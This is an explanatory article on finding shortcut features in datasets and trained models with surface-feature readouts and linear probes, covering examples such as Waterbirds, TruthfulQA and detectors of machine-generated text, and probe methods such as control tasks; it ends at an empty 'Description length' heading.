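# Finding Shortcut Features in Trained Models with Fixed Feature Sets and Linear Probes

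## What are shortcut features, fixed feature sets and linear probes?

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the available data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. The intended feature is the one the model's makers want it to use. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can score well on them by detecting the grass (the shortcut feature) instead of the cow (the intended feature). It will then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

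Testing the model on more photographs from the same collection cannot reveal the problem, because those show grass too. Researchers use two related methods to look for shortcuts more directly. One turns each input into a fixed list of numbers and fits a linear predictor to those numbers. The other fits a linear predictor to a trained network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

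The term "shortcut learning" owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a review that grouped together many separate failures. One was a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. In a toy example from the review, a small network learned to classify stars and moons from pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It classified new pictures of the same kind easily, but could only guess once the experimenters moved the shapes. Classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the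 moons were smaller) works equally well on the original pictures, so testing on pictures of the same kind can't show which rule the network learned. Other papers use "spurious" instead of "shortcut", and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as largely synonymous.

### Waterbirds and landbirds

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled photographs and wants a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The numbers here are invented. The last column gives the accuracy of labelling a photograph "waterbird" if its background is water and "landbird" otherwise.

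| Bird | Background | Photographs | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbird | Land | 25 | 0% |
| Landbird | Water | 25 | 0% |
| Landbird | Land | 475 | 100% |

The rule is right on 950 photographs, or 95%, without using the bird at all. It is wrong on all 50 conflicting examples, where the shortcut feature and the intended feature point to different labels. Overall accuracy is high despite this failure because conflicting examples are rare. Worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of label and shortcut feature, is 0%.

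Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The background rule has an AUC of 0.95 on these photographs, so AUC over the whole set is no better at exposing the shortcut than average accuracy.

The photographs form an audit set when the team uses them to check a trained model for shortcuts. Only the 50 conflicting photographs can distinguish the background rule from a perfect bird recogniser, because the two give identical answers on the other 950. In a group of 25 photographs, a single mistake changes accuracy by four percentage points, so worst-group accuracy from a small audit set is a rough estimate.

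The example is based on a real dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the training waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Because the experimenters planted this shortcut in the training data themselves, anyone who audits a model trained on Waterbirds knows in advance which shortcut to look for. After ordinary training, a standard image network (a ResNet50) classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A similar gap appeared with a shortcut that nobody had planted, in celebrity photographs where gender was correlated with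 hair colour. When the task was to tell blond hair from dark, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy are still in use. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The 60.0% figure is far below 97.3% but well above zero, so the network was not simply applying the background rule. Trained models often mix the two features, so they can rely on a shortcut to varying degrees.

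### The linear readout

Both methods use the same formula. Write φ(x) for a list of numbers computed from an input x. A linear readout multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·φ(x) + b

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. To fit the readout, the researcher sets y to +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds and looks for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

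average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the logistic loss. It is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong. The second term penalises large weights by adding the sum of their squares times a number λ that the researcher picks. Without it, the weights would grow without limit whenever the features separate the examples perfectly, and a readout with more features than examples could fit chance patterns in the examples. Some researchers penalise the absolute sizes of the weights instead, which drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves fewer features to inspect.

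In the bird photographs, the penalty keeps some weight on the background even when the bird's shape alone is enough to predict the label. Let φ(x) hold one number, +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With no penalty, the best weight is log 19, about 2.94, and the readout gives a 95% probability of "waterbird" to any picture with a water background. If φ(x) also holds a second number for the bird's shape, which matches the label in all 1,000 photographs, the best weights with λ = 0.1 are about 0.91 for shape and 0.69 for background. With λ = 0.01 they are about 2.25 and 1.07. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smaller when a score is spread over two features that mostly agree than when it all rests on one. The background's share of the weight approaches zero only as λ does.

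Yet in both cases the readout classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly, including the conflicting ones. So a readout can put a large weight on a shortcut feature and still have perfect worst-group accuracy.

### What can stand in for φ

A fixed feature set, or feature expansion, is a mapping φ from each input to a list of numbers. The researcher chooses φ before fitting the readout and does not change it during fitting. The methods use different φ but essentially the same readout.

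The simplest φ is a set of hand-made measurements. For the birds, these might include the share of blue pixels along the picture's edge, its average brightness, or the file size. Each number has an obvious meaning, but someone has to think of the measurement first. If a readout can predict the label from the edge pixels alone, there is reason to suspect a shortcut.

Random nonlinear features require no such foresight. They go back to *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007), which used them to speed up training rather than to study shortcuts. Classifiers with curved boundaries were slow to train on large datasets, while linear ones were fast. The paper's first method projects each input onto a line drawn at random, independently of the data, takes the sine and cosine of its position there, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of lines. Rahimi and Recht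 then fitted a linear readout to the results, using squared-error loss instead of logistic loss and the same squared penalty. On a dataset of 32,000 examples, 500 random draws gave 14.9% error after 9 seconds, while a standard nonlinear classifier took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. A linear readout can therefore pick up patterns that are not linear in the raw input, provided φ supplies the nonlinearity. The drawback is that no single random feature has a name that a person would recognise.

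Some feature sets consist of scores on concepts named in advance. A concept bottleneck model predicts the label only from concepts such as "webbed feet" or "water". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original version, in which the network learns during training to predict the concepts first. This requires concept labels on the training data. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) removed that requirement in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by starting from an already trained network. For each concept, they collected images with and without it, 50 pairs in most of their experiments. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations on those images and used the direction that separates the two sets as the concept's vector. A new image's score on the concept is the projection of its activations onto that vector, and a linear readout with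 a penalty on its weights predicts the label from all the scores.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists two other ways to build the bank. One takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the other uses matrix factorisation and then names the directions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also takes its concepts from the network's own representation, and uses multimodal language models to summarise and score them.

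The bank limits what the readout can express. In experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a readout using eight concepts that dermatologists use nearly matched the original network at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963. On a task with 100 everyday image classes, a readout using 170 general visual concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for the original network. Adding a second readout fitted to the raw activations recovered most of the loss, but information about a shortcut can then reach the prediction without passing through any named concept. The researchers also trained models on photographs in which every table appeared with a dog. The weight on "dog" for the class "table" is the one to check for this shortcut, though they caution that such weights may not reflect causal effects.

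A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces the list of numbers without anyone naming concepts in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a much longer list, most of it zeros, and to rebuild the activations from that list. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the low ones to zero. Each entry in the resulting list is called a latent. The decoder holds one direction per latent, scales each direction by the latent's value, and adds the scaled directions and a constant. Training reduces both the squared error of the rebuilt activations and a penalty that discourages nonzero latents. An early application to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), penalised the sum of the latents' sizes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features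 with Sparse Autoencoders*, penalise the number of nonzero latents. Their SAEs for a small language model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as water in the background, whereas a single activation usually mixes several. The training objective doesn't directly reward this, so somebody has to check what each latent stands for.

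Finally, φ(x) can be the activations themselves. The readout is then a linear probe, which the researcher fits to the frozen network's activations to predict a chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for classifiers fitted at every layer of an image network without affecting the network itself. Their probes predicted the same classes as the network. In a ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. They pointed out that a probe can also predict a different set of labels, which makes it useful for finding shortcuts. For example, a probe on a bird classifier can predict the background. Researchers now use probes on language models too. *LPASS* (2025) describes a probe after each layer that predicts a property defined in advance, such as the number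 of lines in a piece of code.

A readout on hand-made measurements or random features of the pixels describes the dataset, because no trained model is involved. Post-hoc concept scores, SAE latents and activations come from a trained network, so a readout on them describes what that network has computed from the data.

### Three questions to keep apart

People often confuse three separate questions: whether the data contains a shortcut, whether the activations contain it, and whether the model relies on it.

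The bird photographs plainly offer a shortcut. Anyone can establish this by counting, before there is any model to examine. Whether a network's activations will contain it depends on the network as well. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that its design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. (Elsewhere they say only that convolutions make location harder to use, which is the safer claim.)

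A shortcut in the data also doesn't determine how much a model will rely on it. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same Waterbirds images in several ways. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training, as already mentioned, 6.7% when ordinary training was stopped early, and 86.0% when early stopping was combined with an objective that minimises the loss in the worst group. Average accuracy stayed above 93% throughout. Worst-group accuracy is an indirect sign of reliance, since a network may also fail on a group because it has had few examples to learn from, but differences this large on identical images cannot come from the data alone. Hermann and colleagues add that whether a model uses a feature depends both on how well the feature predicts the label and on its availability, which is how easily a learner can extract it from the input.

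The usual test for activations is whether a feature is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations on examples not used to fit the probe. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. For example, a bird classifier relies on the background if its output changes when someone moves the same duck from a lake to a forest.

A probe can decode a feature from a network that does not rely on it. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for handwritten digits before training the network. The probe's error was 8% on the raw pixels but 2% on the activations of the random layers, even though the network had not yet learned to use the digit's identity. Koh and colleagues called accurate probes necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a model through concepts, because even when a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear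 how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

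## Can surface features alone show that a dataset offers a shortcut?

Surface features alone can show that a dataset offers a shortcut, if those features should not decide the label. When a linear readout predicts the label well from length, punctuation and formatting alone, a model could do well on the dataset without doing the intended task. This result does not show whether any particular model uses the shortcut.

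### How an audit works

TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In its current form, each of its 790 questions has one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two kinds of answer differ in form. They measured six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. They fitted a logistic regression to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn.

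The readout classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715, without access to the questions. Chance is 50% here because half the answers are correct. When one label is more common, always choosing that label beats 50%, so AUC is the safer measure. It also helps to compare the readout with a model that receives the full input, because a much higher score from that model would mean it uses something the surface features do not capture.

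The next step is to find which features predict the label. One way is to score each feature on its own. On MedHallu, a benchmark of medical answers, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.710 and all six features together gave 0.821, so length was only part of the problem. Another way is to drop one feature at a time, but this can mislead when features overlap. On TruthfulQA, dropping the opening negation changed the AUC by only 0.001, and dropping the negation count lowered it to 0.641. Dropping all the negation features together lowered it to 0.592.

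Finally, the researcher neutralises the feature, for example by putting every text into the same format, deleting the telltale tokens or removing examples, and reruns the test. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strongly reinforced the readout's pattern, refitted the readout, and later put back any pairs that did no harm. The remaining 476 pairs gave an AUC of 0.528. Since the same readout chose which pairs to remove, that low score is weak evidence about features outside the list of six.

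The approach has its roots in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their writing habits left clues to the label. According to Namjoo and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis were right about 67% of the time, and Poliak and colleagues (2018) extended the finding to ten datasets. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, add that Poliak's classifier was 35 percentage points more accurate on SNLI than always guessing the most common label. These partial-input classifiers use every word of the hypothesis, whereas a surface-feature audit replaces the words with a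 few measurements.

### Neutralising and rerunning in three audits from 2026

Detectors of machine-generated text score almost perfectly on some collections of scientific writing. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten of these collections, using up to 10,000 human-written and 10,000 machine-written documents from each. Their 27 features include length, vocabulary variety and the rates of punctuation, digits and capitals, but none measures which words appear. Four concern formatting: the rates of line breaks, runs of whitespace, curly quotation marks and em dashes.

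The measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the class's members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's guesses for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the classes. With two equally common classes, random guessing gives about 0.5, and always choosing the same class gives 0.333. The table shows six of the ten collections.

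| Collection | Macro-F1, 27 features | After normalising the format | AUC, four formatting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
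| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The arXiv abstracts contain a shortcut because the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the language models returned text with few breaks. In the SemEval collection, every human abstract contains a double space and only 2% of the machine-written ones do, so searching for a double space tells them apart with about 99% accuracy. The best of the three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy first tried on the arXiv abstracts reached a macro-F1 of 0.868, well below what the surface features achieve.

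Normalising the text, by collapsing whitespace and converting quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, lowered the readout's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on these three collections and by at most 0.027 on the other seven. GPABench2 and CHEAT remain easy to classify mainly because the human and machine-written abstracts differ in average word length, which nobody can normalise without changing the words.

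The second audit is from *CrisisFake*, in which Zhou and Zhan (2026) built a benchmark of social media posts about nine disasters. They started with 3,000 human posts and used a language model to make three further versions of each: a lightly proofread copy, a new post written from the same facts, and that new post with added emotion. The original and proofread posts count as human and the other two as AI-generated. Zhou and Zhan then fitted a linear probe to the frozen activations of an existing detector, using posts about other disasters. The probe reached an AUC of 0.817 on the benchmark, against 0.521 for the detector itself.

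To check this result, they fitted a logistic regression to seven surface features of each post: its word count, its character count, and whether it contains a bare retweet marker ("RT"), a user mention, a hashtag, a link or an em dash. (Text-only baselines like this one are also used to check other linear probes.) They also deleted the five kinds of marker from every post and repeated the whole probing procedure.

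| Classifier | AUC, original human posts against factual AI posts | AUC, all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven surface features | 0.784 | 0.733 |
| Linear probe | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Linear probe, markers deleted | 0.594 | 0.735 |

On the original human posts and factual AI posts, the seven surface features did better than the probe. The probe's AUC there was 0.733, which is 0.233 above chance, and deleting the markers removed 0.139 of that margin, about 60%. Over all four versions, deleting them removed 0.082 of 0.317, about 26%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which posts are compared. A linear probe fitted only to these two versions reached 0.804, slightly above the surface features, so 0.733 is not the most that a linear probe can extract.

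Part of the shortcut came from cleaning the data. Zhou and Zhan had removed user mentions that appeared only in the AI versions, which left a stranded "RT" in 10.8% of AI posts and in no human ones. Deleting the markers did not equalise length, and the factual AI posts were shorter on average (12.8 words against 15.3), so some of the remaining 0.594 may still come from a surface feature.

Neutralising made much less difference in the third audit. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined the ISOT fake-news corpus, which combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The features were counts of words and word pairs, weighted so that terms found in many articles count for less. Verma fitted linear classifiers under 20 conditions that varied the cleaning, the features and the way of splitting the data. Unlike the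 features in the other two audits, word counts include the content, so a high score alone is not suspicious, and the evidence comes from how the results change across conditions.

A classifier that received only the article's subject label had an F1 of 1.000, because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in common. "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. But removing "Reuters" and the duplicates lowered a text classifier's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and the F1 was still 0.926. The heaviest of these words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of a news agency, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with embedded media.

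The classifiers could have learned something about truth as well as house style. Verma tested this by training two linear classifiers and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the whole corpus and evaluating them on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than always answering "real". The comparison is imperfect because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, but the results show no sign of a general ability to recognise false claims.

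Neutralising therefore works best when someone can name the cue and remove it, as with line breaks but not with a news agency's house style. A small drop after neutralising can mean that the removed cue mattered little, or that other cues carry the same information.

### Does a high score mean that models use the shortcut?

A model with access to the full input may use it even when part of the input would be enough to score well. Srikanth and Rudinger trained one model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on premises and hypotheses together, which reached 91%. They then took examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had classified correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still give the old label.

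The full-input model gave the new label in about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples. Accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment, contrary to the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. The model clearly used the premise, though not always enough to override the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input classifiers "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a model could ignore the rest of the input, but not that it does.

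Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that the same shortcut affected some models much more than others. They changed only the formatting of machine-written abstracts, giving them the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of human ones. As a control, they made the same kind of edit with machine-style formatting. For the public detector chatgpt-detector-roberta, human-style formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts, over and above the control. The paper's abstract puts this share at 20–27%, but those figures match the average drop in the detector's score (0.20 to 0.27). The average score of another detector, RADAR, hardly changed.

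Some models cannot use the shortcut at all. DeBERTa, one of the language models that Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained as detectors, has a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) that discards line breaks and extra spaces. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv abstracts, while RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps this whitespace, reached at least 0.995. Despite their higher score on the abstracts, the RoBERTa detectors scored only 0.333 on four collections without the formatting difference, which means that they put every document in the same class. After training on normalised text, their average rose to 0.652.

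An audit can still help predict where a detector will rely on surface features. Across the ten collections, the 27-feature readout's score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of chatgpt-detector-roberta's decisions that reformatting reversed. The score did not predict how badly detectors trained on one collection would do on the others (the correlation was −0.16). Ten collections are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

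### Missed shortcuts and legitimate evidence

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the readout can only find shortcuts that the list of features captures, and partial-input classifiers miss any pattern that involves both halves of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this by giving a hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI the last noun of the premise as well. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. One noun cannot convey what a premise says, so the gain points to another shortcut that the hypothesis-only test could not detect.

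A linear readout can also miss a shortcut when every relevant feature is on the list. Suppose a post is positive when it contains a hashtag or a link but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature alone gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does every weighted sum of the two, although a small neural network could learn the rule perfectly. The readout would find the rule if the researcher added a third feature equal to the product of the other two. The random nonlinear features from the previous section can also help in such cases.

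A high score can also mislead because a surface feature may be legitimate evidence. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so a correct answer will often begin with "No", and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate there. Writing style is an even clearer case when the task is to identify who wrote a text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat the line breaks as spurious because they come from how people collected the documents, but they treat the difference in word length as a real difference between human and machine writing.

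It helps to ask whether the feature will still predict the label where people will use the model. Line breaks will stop predicting it if the next human abstracts come from a different source. Word length might still predict it, but only while language models keep writing the same way. In *CrisisFake*, 46.0% of the original human posts and 29.3% of the factual AI posts contain a hashtag. Some of that gap comes from cleaning, since the researchers removed hashtags that the language model had invented, and some may reflect how people post. Deleting all hashtags removes both parts of the gap, so the 60% loss may include some legitimate evidence.

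### Do shortcuts have the largest weights?

*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) proposes a way to find shortcuts without first deciding which features are suspicious. The method fits a logistic regression to all the raw inputs and flags any feature whose absolute weight is more than twice the average absolute weight. It assumes that shortcuts are linear in the inputs while the intended relationship is more complicated. On the Adult Census data, where the task is to predict income, it flagged capital gain, which had a weight of 23.63 against a threshold of 8.71.

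The size of a weight depends on the units of the feature. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the numbers 100 times larger and an unpenalised weight 100 times smaller, without changing the predictions. A weight of 23.63 per dollar would let a single dollar of capital gain settle the prediction, so the column was presumably rescaled, but Rodriguez-Alvarez does not state how. A different scale could change the result. The threshold implies that the weights of the other eight of the nine features add up to about 15.6. Recording capital gain in units a tenth as large would reduce its weight to 2.36 and the threshold to 3.98, and the method would no longer flag it.

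Standardising the features, by dividing each by its standard deviation, removes the dependence on units but doesn't solve the problem of features that share information. A squared penalty spreads weight evenly over identical columns. If four copies of the capital gain column shared the weight of 23.63, each would have about 5.9, below a threshold of about 6.5, even though the data would contain the same shortcut. The result also depends on the type of penalty. When Rodriguez-Alvarez penalised the absolute sizes of the weights instead, the weight went to "Husband", a category of family relationship, rather than to capital gain.

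A feature can also have a large weight even though it rarely matters. In Zhou and Zhan's seven-feature readout, the bare retweet marker had the largest weight. It is almost conclusive when present, but it appears in only 10.8% of AI posts. Used alone to separate original human posts from factual AI posts, it would give an AUC of 0.554. The absence of user mentions is a stronger cue on its own and would give an AUC of 0.684, because mentions appear in 42.8% of those human posts and 6.1% of the AI ones.

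Even a reliable ranking of the weights would not separate shortcuts from intended features, because intended features can also have large weights. In the bird example of the previous section, the bird's shape had a larger weight than the background. In the census data, a large capital gain is real evidence of a high income. Rodriguez-Alvarez gave low-income people in the data very large capital gains and found that a neural network changed its prediction every time. The paper presents this as proof that the network relies on a shortcut. The result does show that the network relies on capital gain, but predicting a high income for someone with a very large capital gain may be correct.

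## How is a probe trained, and what does its score mean?

A linear probe's score on held-out examples shows whether a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but not whether the network did anything to extract it. A probe can succeed partly by memorising, and the label may be just as easy to predict from the raw text. Researchers check for these problems with control tasks, description length and baselines that don't use the activations.

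### One probe, step by step

When small language models cannot answer a question, some refuse and others make up an answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether a probe can predict which will happen before the model produces its first word. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model refused 147 and got 402 wrong, and these 549 questions are the probe's examples.

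A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. The researcher must choose a layer and a token. Kazei used the last token of the prompt, because its activations can depend on the whole prompt and the model computes the first word of its answer from them. This gives 2,048 activations per question at each layer. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

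The alternative is to pool over all the tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted one score for a whole text so they could flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Their probes compute a score θ·a for each token, where θ is the probe's weights and a is the token's activations, and then combine the scores. Suppose one token in a 100-token message scores 20 and the others score −1. The mean is −0.79 and the maximum is 20, so a mean probe and a max probe would classify the message differently. An attention probe fits a second list of weights that determines how much each token counts. It did best on the development data, but only slightly better than the mean probe. Probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. An attention probe is not strictly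 linear, because its token weights also depend on the activations.

The next step is to standardise the activations, using averages and standard deviations from the training examples only. Activations vary widely in size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Without this step, the penalty on weights would barely limit the influence of an activation that large.

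Kazei fitted the readout by logistic regression. Li and Subramani used ridge regression instead, which replaces the logistic loss with squared error and has an exact solution. Let X have one row of activations per training example, and let Y have one column per class, with a 1 in the column of the example's class and 0 elsewhere. The weights W that minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

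where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a new example's activations by W gives one score per class, and the highest score wins. With a single activation and a single column, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 60 and Σx² is 100, the weight is 0.6 with no penalty and 0.3 with λ = 100. When there are more activations than examples, XᵀX has no inverse, and adding λI fixes that.

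The researcher should choose the penalty λ on validation data, separate from both the training and the test examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) holds out a tenth of the data at a time for the final score and picks the penalty with a second round of cross-validation inside the remaining nine tenths. Texts from the same source always stay together, so a near-copy of a test example cannot end up in the training data. Kazei was less strict, keeping the software's default penalty and letting questions from the same template fall on both sides of a split.

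The layer should also be chosen without using the test examples, because picking the layer that scores highest on them makes the score too optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on their training data, and *Why2Speak* (2026) selects the layer within the training folds. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers using the same folds that produced the reported score, and acknowledges that this slightly favours the probe.

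On held-out questions, Kazei's probe had an accuracy of 89.4% and an AUC of 0.944. A high AUC does not guarantee a usable detector. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUC of 0.916 on six new datasets, but their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations when the threshold was set so that 1% of low-stakes ones were flagged.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

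Suppose a researcher has 200 examples with 4,096 activations each, and no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. To fit the labels perfectly, the probe's 4,096 weights must satisfy 200 equations of the form w·x = y. A solution exists for every possible labelling, including one chosen by coin flips.

For example, suppose two examples have activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The weights (1, −1, 0) give the labels +1 and −1, and the weights (1, 1, 0) give +1 and +1. Reversing the signs of the weights gives the other two labellings. With 200 examples, the weights w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y fit the labels exactly, whatever y contains. Adding data helps only slowly, because a linear probe can still separate random labels more often than not until there are about twice as many examples as activations, or roughly 8,200 examples here.

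Held-out examples test whether a probe has learned a real pattern, because a probe trained on random labels can't predict the labels of new examples better than chance. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used this to check a probe for ten emotions. After the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy on the test set was 10.6%, close to the 10.0% expected from guessing. A much higher accuracy would have meant that information was leaking from the test set into training.

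Reducing the number of weights also limits what a probe can memorise. Kazei replaced the 2,048 activations with the 16 directions along which the training activations vary most. Each round of cross-validation trained on about 439 of the 549 questions, so the probe had about 27 questions for each of its 16 weights. A probe on all 2,048 activations would have had almost five weights per question.

### Control tasks

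A probe can raise its score by memorising, even on held-out data, when the same items appear in training and testing. This is common in probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe can identify a word from its activations and output the tag the word usually had in training, without using any grammatical information they contain.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the random tags have nothing to do with language, the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

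For example, suppose there are two equally common tags and 100 test words, 90 of which also appear in training. A probe that memorises perfectly gets the random tags right for those 90 words and guesses right on about half of the other ten, for an accuracy of about 95%. If it scores 97% on the real tags, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points. A simpler probe that scores 96% on the real tags and 66% on the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points, so its success on the real tags is much harder to explain by memorisation.

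Hewitt and Liang tested probes with 45 tags on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives their results for ELMo's first context-dependent layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

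All four probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large neural network can memorise almost any tagging. Even the plain linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

Li and Subramani ran control tasks on 25 models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, and again found linear probes more selective than small neural networks. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as past tense or plural. It was close to zero for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked"), despite accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the English models. They conclude that the high accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. But a word's base form depends almost entirely on which word it is. A probe for base forms therefore has to learn a mapping from words to labels, as in the control task, so its selectivity would be low even if the activations encoded base forms perfectly.

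*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to control tasks, because a lookup table with one label per word solves them ideally, whereas in real language a word's label can depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is more reliable for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks.

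The method also requires items that recur, such as words that keep the same random label in training and testing. Kazei's probe makes one prediction per question, so it has no equivalent items.

### Description length

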